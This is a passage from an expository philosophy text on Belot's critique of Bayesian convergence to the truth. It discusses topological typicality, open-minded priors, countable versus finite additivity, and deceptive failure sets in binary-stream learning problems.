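One of these methods matches the learner with the two devices exactly. From the first bit on, that learner's posterior for H is at least one half exactly when the current run of 0s is longer than the whole record up to and including the last 1. Someone who had never heard of probability could use the same test, answering "the 1s have stopped" when the run is that long and "they haven't stopped" otherwise. By Belot's standard, this person and the Bayesian succeed and fail on exactly the same streams. But this person can admit that the rule might fail, perhaps because somebody could be timing the 1s to defeat it, while the Bayesian with this prior has to give that possibility probability zero.

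Background knowledge can make such questions tractable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many ravens are black or all but finitely many are white. The ornithologist can start with either answer and switch whenever more than 70% of the ravens so far have the other colour. This rule always ends with the right answer because the ornithologist's assumption excludes every stream in which both colours keep appearing, so the exceptions eventually run out while the true majority keeps growing. For H, the corresponding assumption would be that the stream is eventually all 0s or eventually all 1s, and Belot's learner has no reason to believe that.

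Belot (2017), in *Objectivity and Bias*, argues that problems without a guaranteed route to the truth also cause trouble for two other views of rationality. On the first, guaranteed convergence to the truth is the mark of a good method. On the second, any given body of evidence permits only one rational response.

### The objection is to the certainty

Belot objects that Bayesians have to be certain their failures won't happen. The objection isn't to the failures themselves, since every method has some. To illustrate this, Belot imagines someone choosing a prior for such a question and comparing the candidates' failure sets.

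The fair-coin prior fails only on the eventually-zero streams, but some of these are very simple, such as the stream of all 0s. So the chooser might move half of the prior to the stopping device. The new prior succeeds on every eventually-zero stream, but it is open-minded, so its failure set is comeagre, whereas the old one was meagre. Moving only a millionth of the prior has much the same effect, except that each reversal takes about 20 more 0s. The chooser could also give some probability to the stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on. The learner would then recognize that stream and reach the truth, but it would still fail on a stream with 1s at positions 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. Each change produces a different failure set, and the new prior gives that set probability zero.

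A sensible person might choose one of these priors as the best available and still think there is some chance that the data will be of a kind it can't handle. A Bayesian can't coherently think this, because adopting the method means adopting the prior, and under the prior that chance is zero. Belot calls this "a bizarre limitation", and an unwelcome one for people drawn to Bayesianism by its apparent flexibility. The learner can't even be slightly less confident of learning the truth about H than of learning the bias of a coin, although the coin's bias is easy to learn and H is intractable.

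Skyrms's defence suggests the reply that a learner with a definite doubt can put it into the prior. A learner who suspects that somebody is timing the 1s can give some probability to a third device that does so, and can then detect it. This works for any doubt that picks out a particular set of streams in advance, but not for the general doubt that, whatever prior one ends up with, the actual stream may be one on which that prior fails. If the learner changes its prior to make room for this doubt, the failure set changes too, and the doubt is now about a different set. A defender of Skyrms could say that someone with the general doubt hasn't finished forming an opinion. But people often trust a method while suspecting that it has some flaw they haven't found, and this doesn't seem irrational.

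Belot's argument requires only that such modesty be permissible. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, stress this because several critics had taken Belot to say that modesty is compulsory. They compare the argument to de Finetti's case for the infinite lottery. De Finetti claimed only that a rational person may consider such a lottery fair.

Belot doesn't claim that comeagre sets should always get positive probability, which is impossible because every prior gives probability zero to some comeagre set. His complaint is that these sets include the learner's own failure set, when one might have hoped they would all be obscure and of no interest to epistemologists. The objection doesn't rest only on topological size, which some critics say has no bearing on belief. Huttegger sets the topological argument aside and still finds it troubling that the theorem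 applies in the same way to infinite hypotheses that finite data can approximate and to those about which the data can always mislead.

### Sceptical scenarios and a ban on open minds

Belot considers two ways a Bayesian might defend the certainty. One is to treat the streams in the failure set as mere sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that all our experience is an illusion. If it is reasonable to give such scenarios probability zero, the size of the failure set does not count against the Bayesian.

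Belot replies that these streams are nothing like ordinary sceptical scenarios. If all our experience were an illusion, there might be no observation that could reveal it. In Belot's problem, observation eventually rules out each stream except the actual one. A learner with full support concentrates its belief on smaller and smaller cylinders around that stream. If the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10 and 22, the learner sees this and rules out every stream that differs anywhere in the first 22 bits. Its evidence is accurate and, in the long run, complete, but it never settles on the right answer about H.

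The other defence is that rationality forbids open-minded priors for questions like this. Belot answers with an example involving Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. A record shows, second by second, which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to the centre of Saturn, and an observer wants to know whether the whole record is periodic. The observer thinks the motion is probably chaotic, in which case the record won't be periodic but will imitate periodic records for long stretches. The observer also thinks there is some chance that the motion is periodic, but that the pattern would then probably be very complicated. Belot asks whether rationality really requires that some finite record would settle the observer's opinion for good, no matter what came later.

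It is hard to see why open-mindedness should be banned. A learner fails to be open-minded only if some finite record would make it completely certain about a question that the record leaves open. A ban would therefore require every learner to be ready to become certain in this way. Bayesians usually advise against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that the evidence hasn't settled.

Belot supports the point about imitation with a topological result. For every number n, a typical stream begins with some string repeated n times in a row. In the Banach–Mazur game, Alter can ensure this by adding n copies of the whole record on the nth turn. This doesn't show that a chaotic moon would behave the same way. A fair coin, for instance, has less than a one in 500 chance of producing a stream that begins with some string ten times in a row. The Hyperion example depends instead on the observer's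 beliefs about the physics, which seem reasonable enough.

Belot also points out that a ban would not solve a closely related problem. Every Bayesian that forecasts the next bit is certain that its forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run. But *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) proves that every forecaster, open-minded or not, fails to match them on a comeagre set of streams.

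## Whether topological size should guide confidence

An open-minded learner assigns probability zero to its failure set for H, although that set is comeagre. This is a problem for Bayesians only if a set's topological size bears on how confident a reasonable person may be that the actual stream lies outside it. Several critics have replied that it does not.

### Closeness and belief

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability, for a Bayesian, is a theory of rational belief. A coherent agent can give probability one to a meagre set, a finite set or even a single stream. Huttegger takes Belot to assume something like the principle that every comeagre set should have positive probability, and sees no reason to expect such a principle to hold.

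The two kinds of size also behave differently when the streams are recoded. Suppose a clerk cuts each stream, from the left, into the blocks 0, 10 and 11, and writes 00 for each 0, 01 for each 10 and 1 for each 11 before the learner sees it. Each stream can be cut in only one way, the rewriting can be reversed, and a long beginning of either version fixes a long beginning of the other. Such a recoding is called a homeomorphism. It always turns meagre sets into meagre sets, but it need not preserve probabilities. If the original bits are tosses of a fair coin, then in the long run half the blocks are 0, a quarter are 10 and a quarter are 11, so two in seven of the clerk's bits are 1s. The recoding therefore turns a set with probability one under the fair-coin prior into a set with probability zero under the same prior.

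Belot counts this stability as a strength of the topological notion. He says that the space of hypotheses in the usual Bayesian problem comes with a notion of convergence but no natural measure, so it makes sense to judge size by convergence alone. Huttegger treats the same fact as a sign that the two theories are independent. The clerk's stream gives Huttegger some support. A learner who knows about the coin and the clerk should be certain that the proportion of 1s will tend to two sevenths, because it knows how the bits arise. Topology can't supply this certainty, because the recoding makes no topological difference.

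Huttegger admits that this reply, though it seems correct, will probably not persuade anyone who already shares Belot's worry, and then questions whether a learner can learn infinite streams at all.

### Rules that would require modesty

Jessica Cisewski and four co-authors, four of whom later wrote *Deceptive Credences* with Gong, took a more direct route in 2018 and looked at what Belot's premise would imply. As Nielsen and Stewart report, they read the argument as resting on two conditions:

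1. Do not give probability 1 to a meagre set.
2. Give probability 0 to every hypothesis that is a meagre set.

A fair coin provides a counterexample to condition 1. Someone who knows that the coin is fair should be certain that the proportion of 1s will tend to one half. The streams with this property form a meagre set, so condition 1 would make this certainty irrational. Nielsen and Stewart got this example from Belot himself. A stream is normal if every finite string appears in it as often as it would in fair tosses. *A fresh look at the notion of normality* (2020) proves that the normal streams also form a meagre set, whatever growing sequence of finite windows one uses for the counting.

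The trouble isn't special to fair coins, since no countably additive prior satisfies condition 1. To see why for the fair-coin prior, list the eventually-zero streams and pick a number k. Take the cylinder fixed by the first k + 1 bits of the first stream, the cylinder fixed by the first k + 2 bits of the second, and so on. Together these cylinders have probability at most

1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + 1/2^(k+3) + … = 1/2^k

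But every finite string begins some eventually-zero stream, so the streams outside these cylinders form a nowhere dense set. If we repeat this for every k, the streams covered every time form a comeagre set. Its probability is below 1/2^k for every k, so it is zero. The remaining streams form a meagre set with probability one. The same construction works for any other countably additive prior if we start from a countable dense set of streams that each have probability zero and use longer cylinders where necessary.

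Condition 2 is more demanding, and it would undermine Belot's own argument. H is true on only countably many streams, so it is a meagre set. A learner who obeyed condition 2 would have to give H a prior probability of zero, which no data could raise. Belot's complaint is about priors that are open-minded about H, and condition 2 would rule them all out.

The condition would also require a strange belief about frequencies. According to Gong and colleagues, Cisewski and her co-authors proved that it is topologically typical for the proportion of 1s to swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. In the Banach–Mazur game, Alter can force this whatever Ego does. On the nth turn, Alter counts the bits so far and writes n times that many 1s, then counts all the bits again and writes n times that many 0s. On the ninth turn, this takes the proportion of 1s to at least 9/10 and then down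 to at most 1/10, and on the ninety-ninth, to at least 99/100 and then down to at most 1/100.

Aveni and Leonetti (2021), in *Most numbers are not normal*, prove a stronger result about the digits of real numbers, extending a 2004 theorem by Olsen. For a typical number written in base two, the running proportion of 1s comes arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, infinitely often, and the share of stages at which it is near each value doesn't shrink to zero. Similar results hold for longer strings of digits and for every other base.

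A learner who gave every meagre set probability zero would therefore be certain, before the first toss, that the proportion of 1s will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Gong and colleagues point out that it would stay certain whatever it observed. After a million tosses with the proportion close to one half, it would still be certain that the proportion will some day be above 0.99 and later below 0.01. Giving meagre sets probability zero therefore doesn't answer the complaint that Bayesians are too sure of themselves.

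### Modesty as a permission

Nielsen and Stewart agree that these conditions are untenable, but deny that Belot needs either of them. They note that Huttegger and the philosopher Brian Weatherson had also read Belot as laying down a requirement. On their own reading, the premise is much weaker:

3. It is permissible, in some circumstances, to give positive probability to a comeagre failure set.

The weaker premise is compatible with the fair coin example. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may be certain that the proportion of 1s will tend to one half, while someone with a different problem may have doubts. The premise is still enough for Belot's conclusion, because by Lévy's theorem no countably additive prior can assign positive probability to its own failure set.

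De Finetti's case for the infinite lottery has the same structure, since he too asked only that we be allowed to think the lottery fair. One can respond that it is unreasonable to think so. Howson, for example, defends a rule that excludes the lottery, while leaving open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

Another response grants that the opinion looks reasonable but argues that countable additivity is worth more than the freedom to hold it. A standard argument for this uses bets. Suppose someone gives each ticket probability zero and is certain that one of them will win. They should see nothing unfair in promising, for no payment, to hand over a dollar if ticket 1 wins, and they should be just as willing to make the same promise about every other ticket. But if they make all these promises, they lose a dollar whichever ticket wins. Countable additivity is also very useful in mathematics.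 Defenders of de Finetti have answered both points. A Bayesian could reply to Belot in similar ways, either by denying that doubt about one's own success is reasonable or by arguing that it is worth giving up.

The lottery comparison is less helpful to Belot in one respect. The obvious reason to think the lottery is fair is that nothing favours one ticket over another. Belot needs a comparable reason to think that the actual stream may lie in the failure set, and topological size is supposed to provide it.

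Nielsen and Stewart's last condition came out of a dispute over a reply to Belot by the philosopher Adam Elga, who had described a merely finitely additive prior that is modest about a particular hypothesis. Cisewski and her co-authors objected that this prior is immodest about a closely related one. A single case of permissible modesty is enough for condition 3, so the objection misses its target, but it suggested a stronger premise:

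4. It is permissible, in some circumstances, to give positive probability to every comeagre failure set.

This requires a prior to be modest about every hypothesis on which it typically fails. It is still weaker than condition 1, because it only permits something and applies only to failure sets, not to all comeagre sets.

The difference between permitting and requiring also matters for Huttegger's doubts about open-mindedness. No prior can be open-minded about every hypothesis, because only countably many streams can each have positive probability, and a learner who gives a stream probability zero can never come to believe in it. Huttegger adds an example in which a closed mind seems sensible. A learner thinks that the bits are tosses of a coin whose bias is some rational number, and gives each rational bias, including 0 and 1, a positive probability. Once it has seen both a 0 and a 1, it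 is certain that the stream is not eventually constant, because every bias it still considers possible gives eventually constant streams probability zero. The example shows that a learner doesn't have to be open-minded about such hypotheses, but Belot needs only that a learner sometimes may be, as in the case of Hyperion.

### Whether topology is more objective than a prior

Zaffora Blando explains why the mismatch between the two kinds of size might seem alarming. Topological size, unlike probability, doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, so the comeagre failure set looks like an outside fact that the learner is refusing to take into account.

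However, that fact depends on the choice of topology. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024), which applies both notions of typicality to a class of statistical models, notes that the topological results can change with the topology. It also points out that the real line splits into a meagre set and a set of length zero, so a set can be small by one notion while its complement is small by the other. Belot mentions in a footnote an unorthodox topology on the numbers between 0 and 1 whose meagre sets are exactly the sets of length zero. If a learner with the fair-coin prior judged size by the corresponding topology on streams, all its failure sets would be meagre.

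Belot also describes a symmetry between the two notions. If one assumes the continuum hypothesis, a standard but unprovable assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, one can rearrange the points of the real line so that every meagre set becomes a set of length zero and every set of length zero becomes a meagre set. Any true statement about meagre sets in purely set-theoretic terms therefore remains true if one swaps the two notions throughout.

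There is a good reason to prefer the usual topology on streams, though. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, build the open sets from the pieces of information a learner could receive. For a learner who sees one bit at a time, these pieces are the cylinders, which generate the usual topology, and its open sets are the verifiable hypotheses. The unorthodox topology has some open sets that no finite observation could verify.

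Genin and Kelly extend this to random samples, which are often logically compatible with every hypothesis about the chances. They call a hypothesis verifiable in this setting if, for any limit on the chance of error, some method stays within the limit and becomes ever more likely to accept the hypothesis when it is true. "The coin is not exactly fair" is verifiable, but "the coin is exactly fair" isn't. Under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of a single topology.

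This weakens Huttegger's claim that topology and belief have little to do with each other, because the topology of the streams describes what evidence can settle. A nowhere dense set, as Zaffora Blando puts it, is a hypothesis that further evidence could refute, whatever the learner has seen so far. But the possibility of refutation doesn't make refutation likely. The hypothesis that every bit is 0 is nowhere dense, and so is any universal law that a single counterexample could overturn at any time. People don't usually consider this alone a reason to doubt a law.

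### Counting the streams instead

Kelly's complaint about uncountable failure sets requires no choice of topology, because it depends only on how many streams a set contains. Any one-to-one relabelling of the streams preserves this number, so it is at least as independent of anyone's opinions as topological size is.

It also applies to cases the topological argument does not cover. One example is the hypothesis that the bits come in matching pairs, such as 00 11 11 00. A simple method gets this right on every stream by answering "true" until a pair fails to match and "false" from then on. A learner with the fair-coin prior gives the hypothesis probability zero, so it fails on every stream where the hypothesis is true. There are uncountably many such streams, but they form a meagre set.

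In this case, however, the learner could choose a better prior. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to a device that tosses a fair coin and records each result twice. After n matching pairs, the odds on that device are 2ⁿ to 1. The posterior for the hypothesis therefore tends to 1 if the pairs keep matching and drops to zero as soon as one doesn't, so the new prior succeeds on every stream. An uncountable failure set may thus show only that the prior was badly chosen, as in Freedman's problem, whereas for H every prior fails on some stream.

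### An easy question with a comeagre failure set

Topological size doesn't distinguish H from the easy problem of learning a coin's bias in the way Belot's contrast between them suggests.

Suppose a learner treats the bits as tosses of a coin and starts with every bias equally likely. Its hypothesis is that the proportion of 1s will converge to a value from 0.4 to 0.6 or, if the proportion has no limit, that the lowest and highest values to which it keeps returning are both in that range. The prior probability of this hypothesis is 0.2. The posterior is close to 1 after a long record with a proportion of 0.5, and close to 0 after a long record with a proportion of 0.9.

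Gong and colleagues use a hypothesis like this to show how a posterior can fail to converge. If the proportion keeps crossing one end of the range and returning, by a clear margin each time, the posterior keeps coming close to both 1 and 0. This happens on every stream where the proportion swings between 0 and 1 forever, and those streams are comeagre. So the learner fails on a topologically typical stream for this ordinary question about a coin, just as it does for H.

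Belot calls the coin problem easy by a different standard, Freedman's consistency. That standard is sensible for somebody who takes for granted that the coin has a fixed bias, since the swinging streams have probability zero under every fixed bias. But the learner with the two devices also meets it, given its own assumptions, because it succeeds with probability one whichever device produces the bits. In both problems, the learner has reason to worry if it suspects that its assumptions about the data source are wrong, but the failure set is comeagre whether or not it suspects this.

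Zaffora Blando points out that Freedman had used topological typicality to assess Bayesian methods long before Belot. This was useful in practice because a prior that failed on most of the possible chances could be compared with one that never failed. In the problem of forecasting the next bit, every forecaster's probabilities typically fail to match the observed frequencies. Belot concludes that if such bad behaviour is suspicious, "*every* prior is under a cloud". Suspicion of every prior can't help anyone choose among them, but it might still be a reason to allow people to doubt the one they choose.

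Nielsen and Stewart, who are quite sympathetic to the view that topology is irrelevant here, say that the argument doesn't explain when and why confidence should follow topological typicality. The Banach–Mazur game suggests a partial explanation. Suppose the learner suspects that somebody who knows its prior can repeatedly add finite strings of bits to the data, while other causes supply the rest. If the failure set is comeagre, the interferer can make the learner fail whatever those other causes do. If the failure set is meagre, the other causes could in principle produce bits that prevent failure. For H, a learner with the fair-coin prior would be safe as long as the other causes kept producing 1s, but the interferer could make an open-minded learner fail whatever they produced.

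Topological size thus measures what an opponent could force, and it gives a learner reason to doubt to the extent that they have reason to suspect an opponent. This supports condition 3 in some circumstances, but it doesn't support the idea that a comeagre failure set is worrying in itself. A Bayesian could also accept all of Belot's claims about topology and give up countable additivity instead, since Nielsen and Stewart prove that some merely finitely additive priors satisfy even condition 4.

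## Giving up countable additivity

Lévy's theorem applies only to countably additive priors, and *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* grants that Bayesians who reject countable additivity avoid Belot's argument. A small change to the stopping device shows how they do it.

### A learner that expects to fail

In the earlier example, the device tossed a fair coin k times before printing 0s forever, and the learner thought small values of k were the most likely. Suppose instead that de Finetti's lottery picks k, so that every value has probability zero. No matter how many bits have arrived, the learner is certain that the device is still tossing, so it gives each string of n bits probability 1/2ⁿ, as it would for a fair coin tossed forever. But it is also certain that the device will eventually stop tossing, and therefore that H ("eventually all 0s") is true.

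Mix this prior equally with the ordinary fair-coin prior, which gives H probability zero. Since the two halves agree about every finite string, no data can favour one over the other. After any string s of n bits,

P(H | s) = (1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) / (1/2ⁿ) = 1/2

The posterior stays at one half on every stream, so every stream is in the failure set, and the learner gives that set probability one. With weights of 1/100 and 99/100, the posterior would stay at 1/100.

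The proof of Lévy's theorem fails at its first step, which approximates H by an event that finitely many bits can settle. That step treats H as a countable union of single streams and picks finitely many that carry nearly all of H's probability. Here H has probability 1/2, but each eventually-zero stream has probability zero, so any finite set of them also has probability zero. Any event that finitely many bits can settle differs from H with probability exactly 1/2, because the probability of every finite string is split equally between H and its denial.

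*Essays on Learning and Induction* proves that this step is the crucial one. If a finitely additive prior has full support, then every hypothesis has stand-ins of any desired accuracy if and only if, for every hypothesis and every margin of error, the learner's probability of being outside that margin at stage n goes to zero as n grows. All countably additive priors meet the stand-in condition, and so do some merely finitely additive ones.

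Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) give a more general construction in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*. They start with a countable set of streams, which they call laws, and a countably additive prior spread over them. The laws could be the eventually-zero streams, or all the streams that a computer program could print. Both the laws and the other streams must be dense. The construction produces a second prior, or "twin", that gives every finite string the same probability as the first prior does but gives the set of laws probability zero.

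For every event F that depends on only finitely many bits, the twin assigns all of F's original probability to the set of streams in F that aren't laws. This is consistent because any finite string of bits can continue into a stream that isn't a law, so two different events F never contain exactly the same set of such streams. By a standard theorem, the assignment extends to all the other hypotheses. Under an equal mixture of the first prior and its twin, the posterior probability that the stream follows a law stays at one half forever.

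In 2016, Adam Elga first answered Belot by giving up countable additivity. He used the hypothesis that the proportion of 1s tends to 0.9. According to Gong and colleagues, his learner assigns probability one to becoming certain of the wrong answer. Nielsen and Stewart report that Cisewski and her co-authors objected to Elga's proofs because they condition on events of probability zero. Cisewski's group offered a variant with the same hypothesis in which the posterior stays at one half on every stream.

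Juhl and Kelly made Kelly's complaint about uncountable failure sets earlier, in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* (1994), using the example of an agent who never gives a universal hypothesis probability zero before a counterexample appears. Only countable additivity guarantees that the streams on which this agent fails have probability zero.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the bits come in matching pairs. The learner puts half its belief on a fair coin and half on a device that tosses a coin k times, records each result twice and then prints only 0s. The probability that k is 0 is 9/10, that k is 1 is 9/100, and so on. Suppose every bit is a 1. The fair coin produces m pairs of 1s with probability 1/4^m. The device produces them only if k is at least m, which has probability 1/10^m, and the first m tosses all give 1s, which has probability 1/2^m. The odds on the hypothesis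 are therefore 1/5^m, or 1/125 after three pairs. So each new pair of 1s makes the learner more certain that some later pair won't match.

The odds also fall to 1/5^m whenever the mth pair is 11, whatever matching pairs came before it. The learner therefore fails on every stream of matching pairs in which 11 appears infinitely often, and there are uncountably many such streams. A countably additive learner with these forecasts must give the set of these streams probability zero. A merely finitely additive learner can make the same forecasts and give the set probability 1/2, by moving the device's half of the prior onto these streams, as a twin moves its probability off the laws.

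### Doubting every typical failure

On the permissive reading, Belot's premise requires only one modest prior. Nielsen and Stewart went further and looked for priors that meet the fourth condition discussed earlier, which is that a prior gives positive probability to every one of its failure sets that is comeagre.

Their Proposition 1 relies on two properties of comeagre sets. Any set that contains a comeagre set is comeagre, and so is the overlap of any two comeagre sets. Using the axiom of choice, one can enlarge the family of comeagre sets, keeping both properties, until, for every set, it contains either that set or its complement but not both. Such a family is called an ultrafilter. One can then give probability 1 to every set in the family and 0 to every other set. Two disjoint sets can't both be in the family, because their overlap is empty. If one of them is in it, so is their union.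 If neither is, both complements are, and so is the overlap of the complements. That overlap is the complement of the union, so the union isn't in the family. The assignment is therefore finitely additive, and it gives every comeagre set probability 1.

By itself, this prior is peculiar. For each n it gives probability 1 to exactly one string of n bits, so it predicts every bit in advance. Together the predicted bits form a single stream, which is meagre, so the prior gives it probability zero. The learner is therefore certain of each bit separately, but also certain that at least one of these predictions will fail.

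Nielsen and Stewart therefore mix the ultrafilter prior with an ordinary one. Suppose the mixture gives equal weight to each, and the ordinary half is the prior of the learner with the two devices. Once the data depart from the predicted stream, they refute the ultrafilter half, and the posterior for H is from then on the same as the old learner's. On a comeagre set of streams, that posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 again and again. The ultrafilter half gives this set probability 1 and the ordinary half gives it probability 0. So the new learner is open-minded about H, with an initial probability of 1/4 for it, and gives probability 1/2 to this set, on which its posterior never settles.

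Nielsen and Stewart concede that priors like this could be mere mathematical curiosities, so their Proposition 2 starts from the priors people actually use. For any assignment of probabilities to finite strings, some finitely additive prior agrees with it on every string and gives probability 1 to every comeagre set.

If a set differs from a finitely settled event F by only a meagre set, the proof gives it the same probability as F. No set gets two values this way, because two different finitely settled events differ by at least a whole cylinder, and no cylinder is meagre. Every countably additive prior therefore has a counterpart that gives the same probabilities for any finite stretch of data but gives every meagre set probability 0. The fair coin's counterpart gives probability 1/1024 to each string of ten bits, but probability 1 to the proportion of 1s swinging forever between values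 near 0 and values near 1.

Proposition 2 yields less modesty than it seems to, though. H is a meagre set, so every such twin starts out certain that H is false and stays certain. Something similar happens with every other hypothesis if the twin has full support. By a standard fact of topology, every measurable hypothesis agrees with some open set except on a meagre set. On a typical stream, the data eventually enter a cylinder entirely inside this open set or entirely outside it. From then on the twin is certain of the hypothesis or of its denial, because it gives meagre sets probability zero, and on a typical stream it is right. Its failure sets are therefore all meagre, so it gives them probability zero too. It satisfies the fourth condition only because it has no comeagre failure sets to doubt, and it is as sure of success on every question as any countably additive learner. Getting doubt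 from Proposition 2 requires mixing the twin with something else.

### Deceptive streams

Gong and colleagues accept that a finitely additive learner can assign positive probability to its own failure, but they deny that this always makes it modest. They argue that much depends on how the learner fails. They sort the streams in a failure set into five grades, from least to most serious, by whether the posterior keeps coming arbitrarily close to the correct truth value and whether it keeps coming arbitrarily close to the wrong one.

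| Grade | Keeps coming close to the truth | Keeps coming close to the false answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | The learner with the two devices asks about H, and 1s arrive at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on |
| B | no | no | The posterior for H stays at one half |
| C | yes | yes | The learner with the two devices asks about H, and each run of 0s is long enough to push the odds on H to 10, then 100, then 1,000 and so on |
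| D | no | yes | A learner asks whether a coin's long-run proportion of 1s lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the proportion creeps up to exactly 0.4 |
| E | no | converges to it | The fair-coin learner asks about H, and every bit is 0 |

In the example for grade D, the learner starts with every bias equally likely, and the range includes 0.4, so the hypothesis is true. If the proportion approaches 0.4 from below slowly enough, the learner repeatedly comes close to ruling out the range. If the proportion also reaches 0.4 now and then, the posterior returns to about one half each time but never gets near 1.

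This ranking puts avoiding false certainty ahead of reaching the truth, so a posterior stuck at one half ranks above one that visits both extremes. Grade E is the worst because a deceived learner is as certain as a successful one and cannot tell from its own beliefs which it is.

Every learner with full support faces deceptive streams of some kind. If it gives probability 1 to a hypothesis that is false on some stream, it stays certain of that hypothesis as it observes the stream. A countably additive learner gives such deception probability zero, but a merely finitely additive learner can give it positive probability. In an example based on *Essays on Learning and Induction*, the learner puts half its belief on a fair coin generating the stream and half on the stream having a single 1, at a position chosen by de Finetti's lottery. Its hypothesis is that the stream contains exactly one 1.

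After ten 0s, the learner's posterior for the hypothesis is 1024/1025. When a 1 arrives, the posterior drops to zero, because a 1 at that position had probability zero under the lottery but not under the coin. It stays at zero even if only 0s follow. So whenever the hypothesis is true, the learner ends up certain that it is false, and the learner gives this outcome a probability of 1/2 in advance. Yet for any late date fixed in advance, the learner is almost certain that its posterior will be close to the truth on that date, since the probability of a serious error after n bits is about 1/2^(n+1). Under countable additivity, a learner that gave probability 1/2 to ending up permanently wrong could not also be this confident about each late date.

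Gong and colleagues prove that Nielsen and Stewart's first construction leads to the same kind of deception. They mix an ultrafilter prior with a countably additive prior that treats the order of the bits as irrelevant, and consider the hypothesis that the proportion of 1s swings between 0 and 1 forever. If the ultrafilter prior has weight 1/10, the hypothesis has prior probability 1/10. Once the data depart from the predicted stream, only the countably additive part remains, and it gives the hypothesis probability zero. So if the hypothesis is true, the learner becomes certain that it is false, except possibly on the predicted stream. The failure set is comeagre and deceptive, and it has probability 1/10.

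Suppose this learner makes a series of decisions that depend on whether the hypothesis is true, such as bets or choices about which theory to accept. On every stream its posterior goes to 0 or 1, and in the long run it decides accordingly, just as it would if it had given deception probability zero. In the paper's words, "Certainty is certainty, full stop." On this view, a doubt that never affects a decision isn't modesty in the ordinary sense.

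### Whether the doubt can matter

This objection doesn't show that the doubt is incoherent, and on the permissive reading Belot asked only that a rational person be allowed to have it. But the objection seems right about these priors. Belot's sensible person wanted to go on using a method while keeping some doubt about it, and the learner with an ultrafilter prior can't do that. As Gong and colleagues point out, once the data leave the predicted stream, its opinions become and stay those of the countably additive half. In the example with the two devices, the probability it gives to failing on H then falls from 1/2 to zero, though it has seen no evidence about whether the 1s will eventually stop that would justify the drop.

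The objection doesn't apply to every finitely additive prior. Cisewski's variant of Elga's example is a grade B failure by Gong and colleagues' classification, and the learner's uncertainty about the hypothesis affects every bet it makes on that hypothesis. The permissive reading needs only one acceptable case, so this example blocks a general version of the objection. But it isn't an attractive case, because the learner is certain that it will never learn anything about the hypothesis.

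An appendix to *Deceptive Credences* contains the materials for a better one. It considers mixtures of a countably additive prior and its twin from Proposition 2. Give weight 0.99 to the prior of the learner with the two devices and weight 0.01 to its twin. The two parts agree on every finite string, so these weights never change. The twin gives H probability zero, which means that after any string s,

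P(H | s) = 0.99 × (the old learner's posterior for H)

If the stream is eventually all 0s, this learner's posterior for H climbs toward 0.99, and if the 1s keep arriving as they would from a fair coin, it tends to 0. Belot's looser standard requires only that the posterior end up on the correct side of one half, and the learner assigns a probability of exactly 0.99 to meeting it for H. The remaining 0.01 is its probability that the data will keep reversing its opinion forever, and no finite run of data changes that probability. Because of this doubt, the learner will never offer odds of more than 99 to 1 on H, however many 0s it sees, while the original learner would eventually offer a million to one.

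Gong and colleagues raise two objections to mixtures of this kind. One is that the hypothesis that the proportion of 1s either has a limit or swings maximally still has an uncountable, deceptive failure set. But the learner gives this set probability zero, and Gong and colleagues' own first result shows that every learner with full support has some deceptive failure sets, so this can't count against the mixture in particular.

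Their other, more serious objection is that the data are irrelevant to whether the proportion of 1s will swing maximally. After a million bits with a steady proportion, the probability that it will is still 0.01, as it was at the start. A defender could reply that no evidence could change this doubt, because it concerns what happens after any finite stretch, and the two parts of the prior agree about every such stretch. But then the doubt doesn't affect any forecast that someone could check or any bet that people could settle within a fixed time. It affects only bets on questions like H, which the data alone can never settle. Belot's complaint was about confidence on such questions, so an effect on those bets is enough for his purposes.

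A pure twin gives probability zero to the proportion of 1s having any limit, so it can't learn the long-run bias of a coin, even though its forecasts of the next thousand tosses are good. Gong and colleagues conclude that Proposition 2 achieves modesty but makes it impossible to learn about the parameters of familiar statistical models. In the mixture, by contrast, the twin has a weight of only 0.01, so the learner can still become nearly 99% confident that the bias lies in a given range.

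### How much confidence survives

Pomatto and Sandroni ask what a learner without countable additivity can still expect to learn. They separate two doubts about induction and name them, loosely, after the philosophers David Hume and Nelson Goodman. A Humean sceptic doubts that data can establish that the stream follows any law. A Goodmanian sceptic may grant that it follows some law, but doubts that data can establish which one. Countable additivity rules out both doubts when every law has positive prior probability. A learner whose prior is the equal mixture described above, of a prior over laws and its twin, has the first doubt without the second. Conditional on there being a law, it becomes certain of the right one, but it never assigns a probability above one half to there being a law.

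For the opposite case, take the eventually-zero streams as the laws. Put half the prior on Belot's list of them, with the all-0 stream first at 0.45, and half on de Finetti's lottery for the position of a single 1. The learner is certain from the outset that the stream follows some law. The lottery gives each position probability 0, so no finite run of 0s reduces the lottery half's weight of 0.5. If only 0s arrive, the posterior for "every bit is 0" climbs only to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. Even after a billion 0s, the learner would think it more likely than not that a 1 is still to come.

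The two doubts are therefore independent, but a learner can't avoid both without a form of countable additivity. Pomatto and Sandroni prove that a prior avoids both exactly when it is countably additive on the events built in finitely many steps from finite strings and individual laws. This is because a learner avoids both doubts only if its posterior for the true law tends to 1, which requires the probability of ever longer beginnings of that law to shrink to the probability of the law itself. In the example, the probability of n 0s shrinks to 0.95, not 0.45, because the lottery's share never goes away.

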